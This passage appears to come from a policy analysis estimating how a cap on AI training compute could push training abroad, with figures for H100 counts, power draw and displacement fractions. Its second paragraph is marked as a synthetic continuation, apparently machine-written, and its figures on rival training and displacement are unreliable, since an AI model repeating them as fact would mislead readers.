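In the first case, the relocated work would need about 240,000 H100s for the whole year, drawing about 340 megawatts. Developers might not find that much capacity abroad in the first few months, even by swapping work between countries. They probably could by the second or third year, if the world's computing capacity kept more than tripling annually and the share abroad at least held steady. The second case would need about 100,000 H100s in foreign-owned clouds, slightly more than ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia.

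The low figure in the last case could be wrong even if no American company left. If American developers stopped at the cap, a foreign rival might see a chance to overtake them and train a larger model than it had planned. The cap would have caused that training too, so if the rival added 10^27 FLOP, the displacement fraction would rise from 0.08 to 0.28. Conditions on chips might restrain a French rival that wanted more from Nvidia, but they would have much less effect on a Chinese developer that already had its chips at home.
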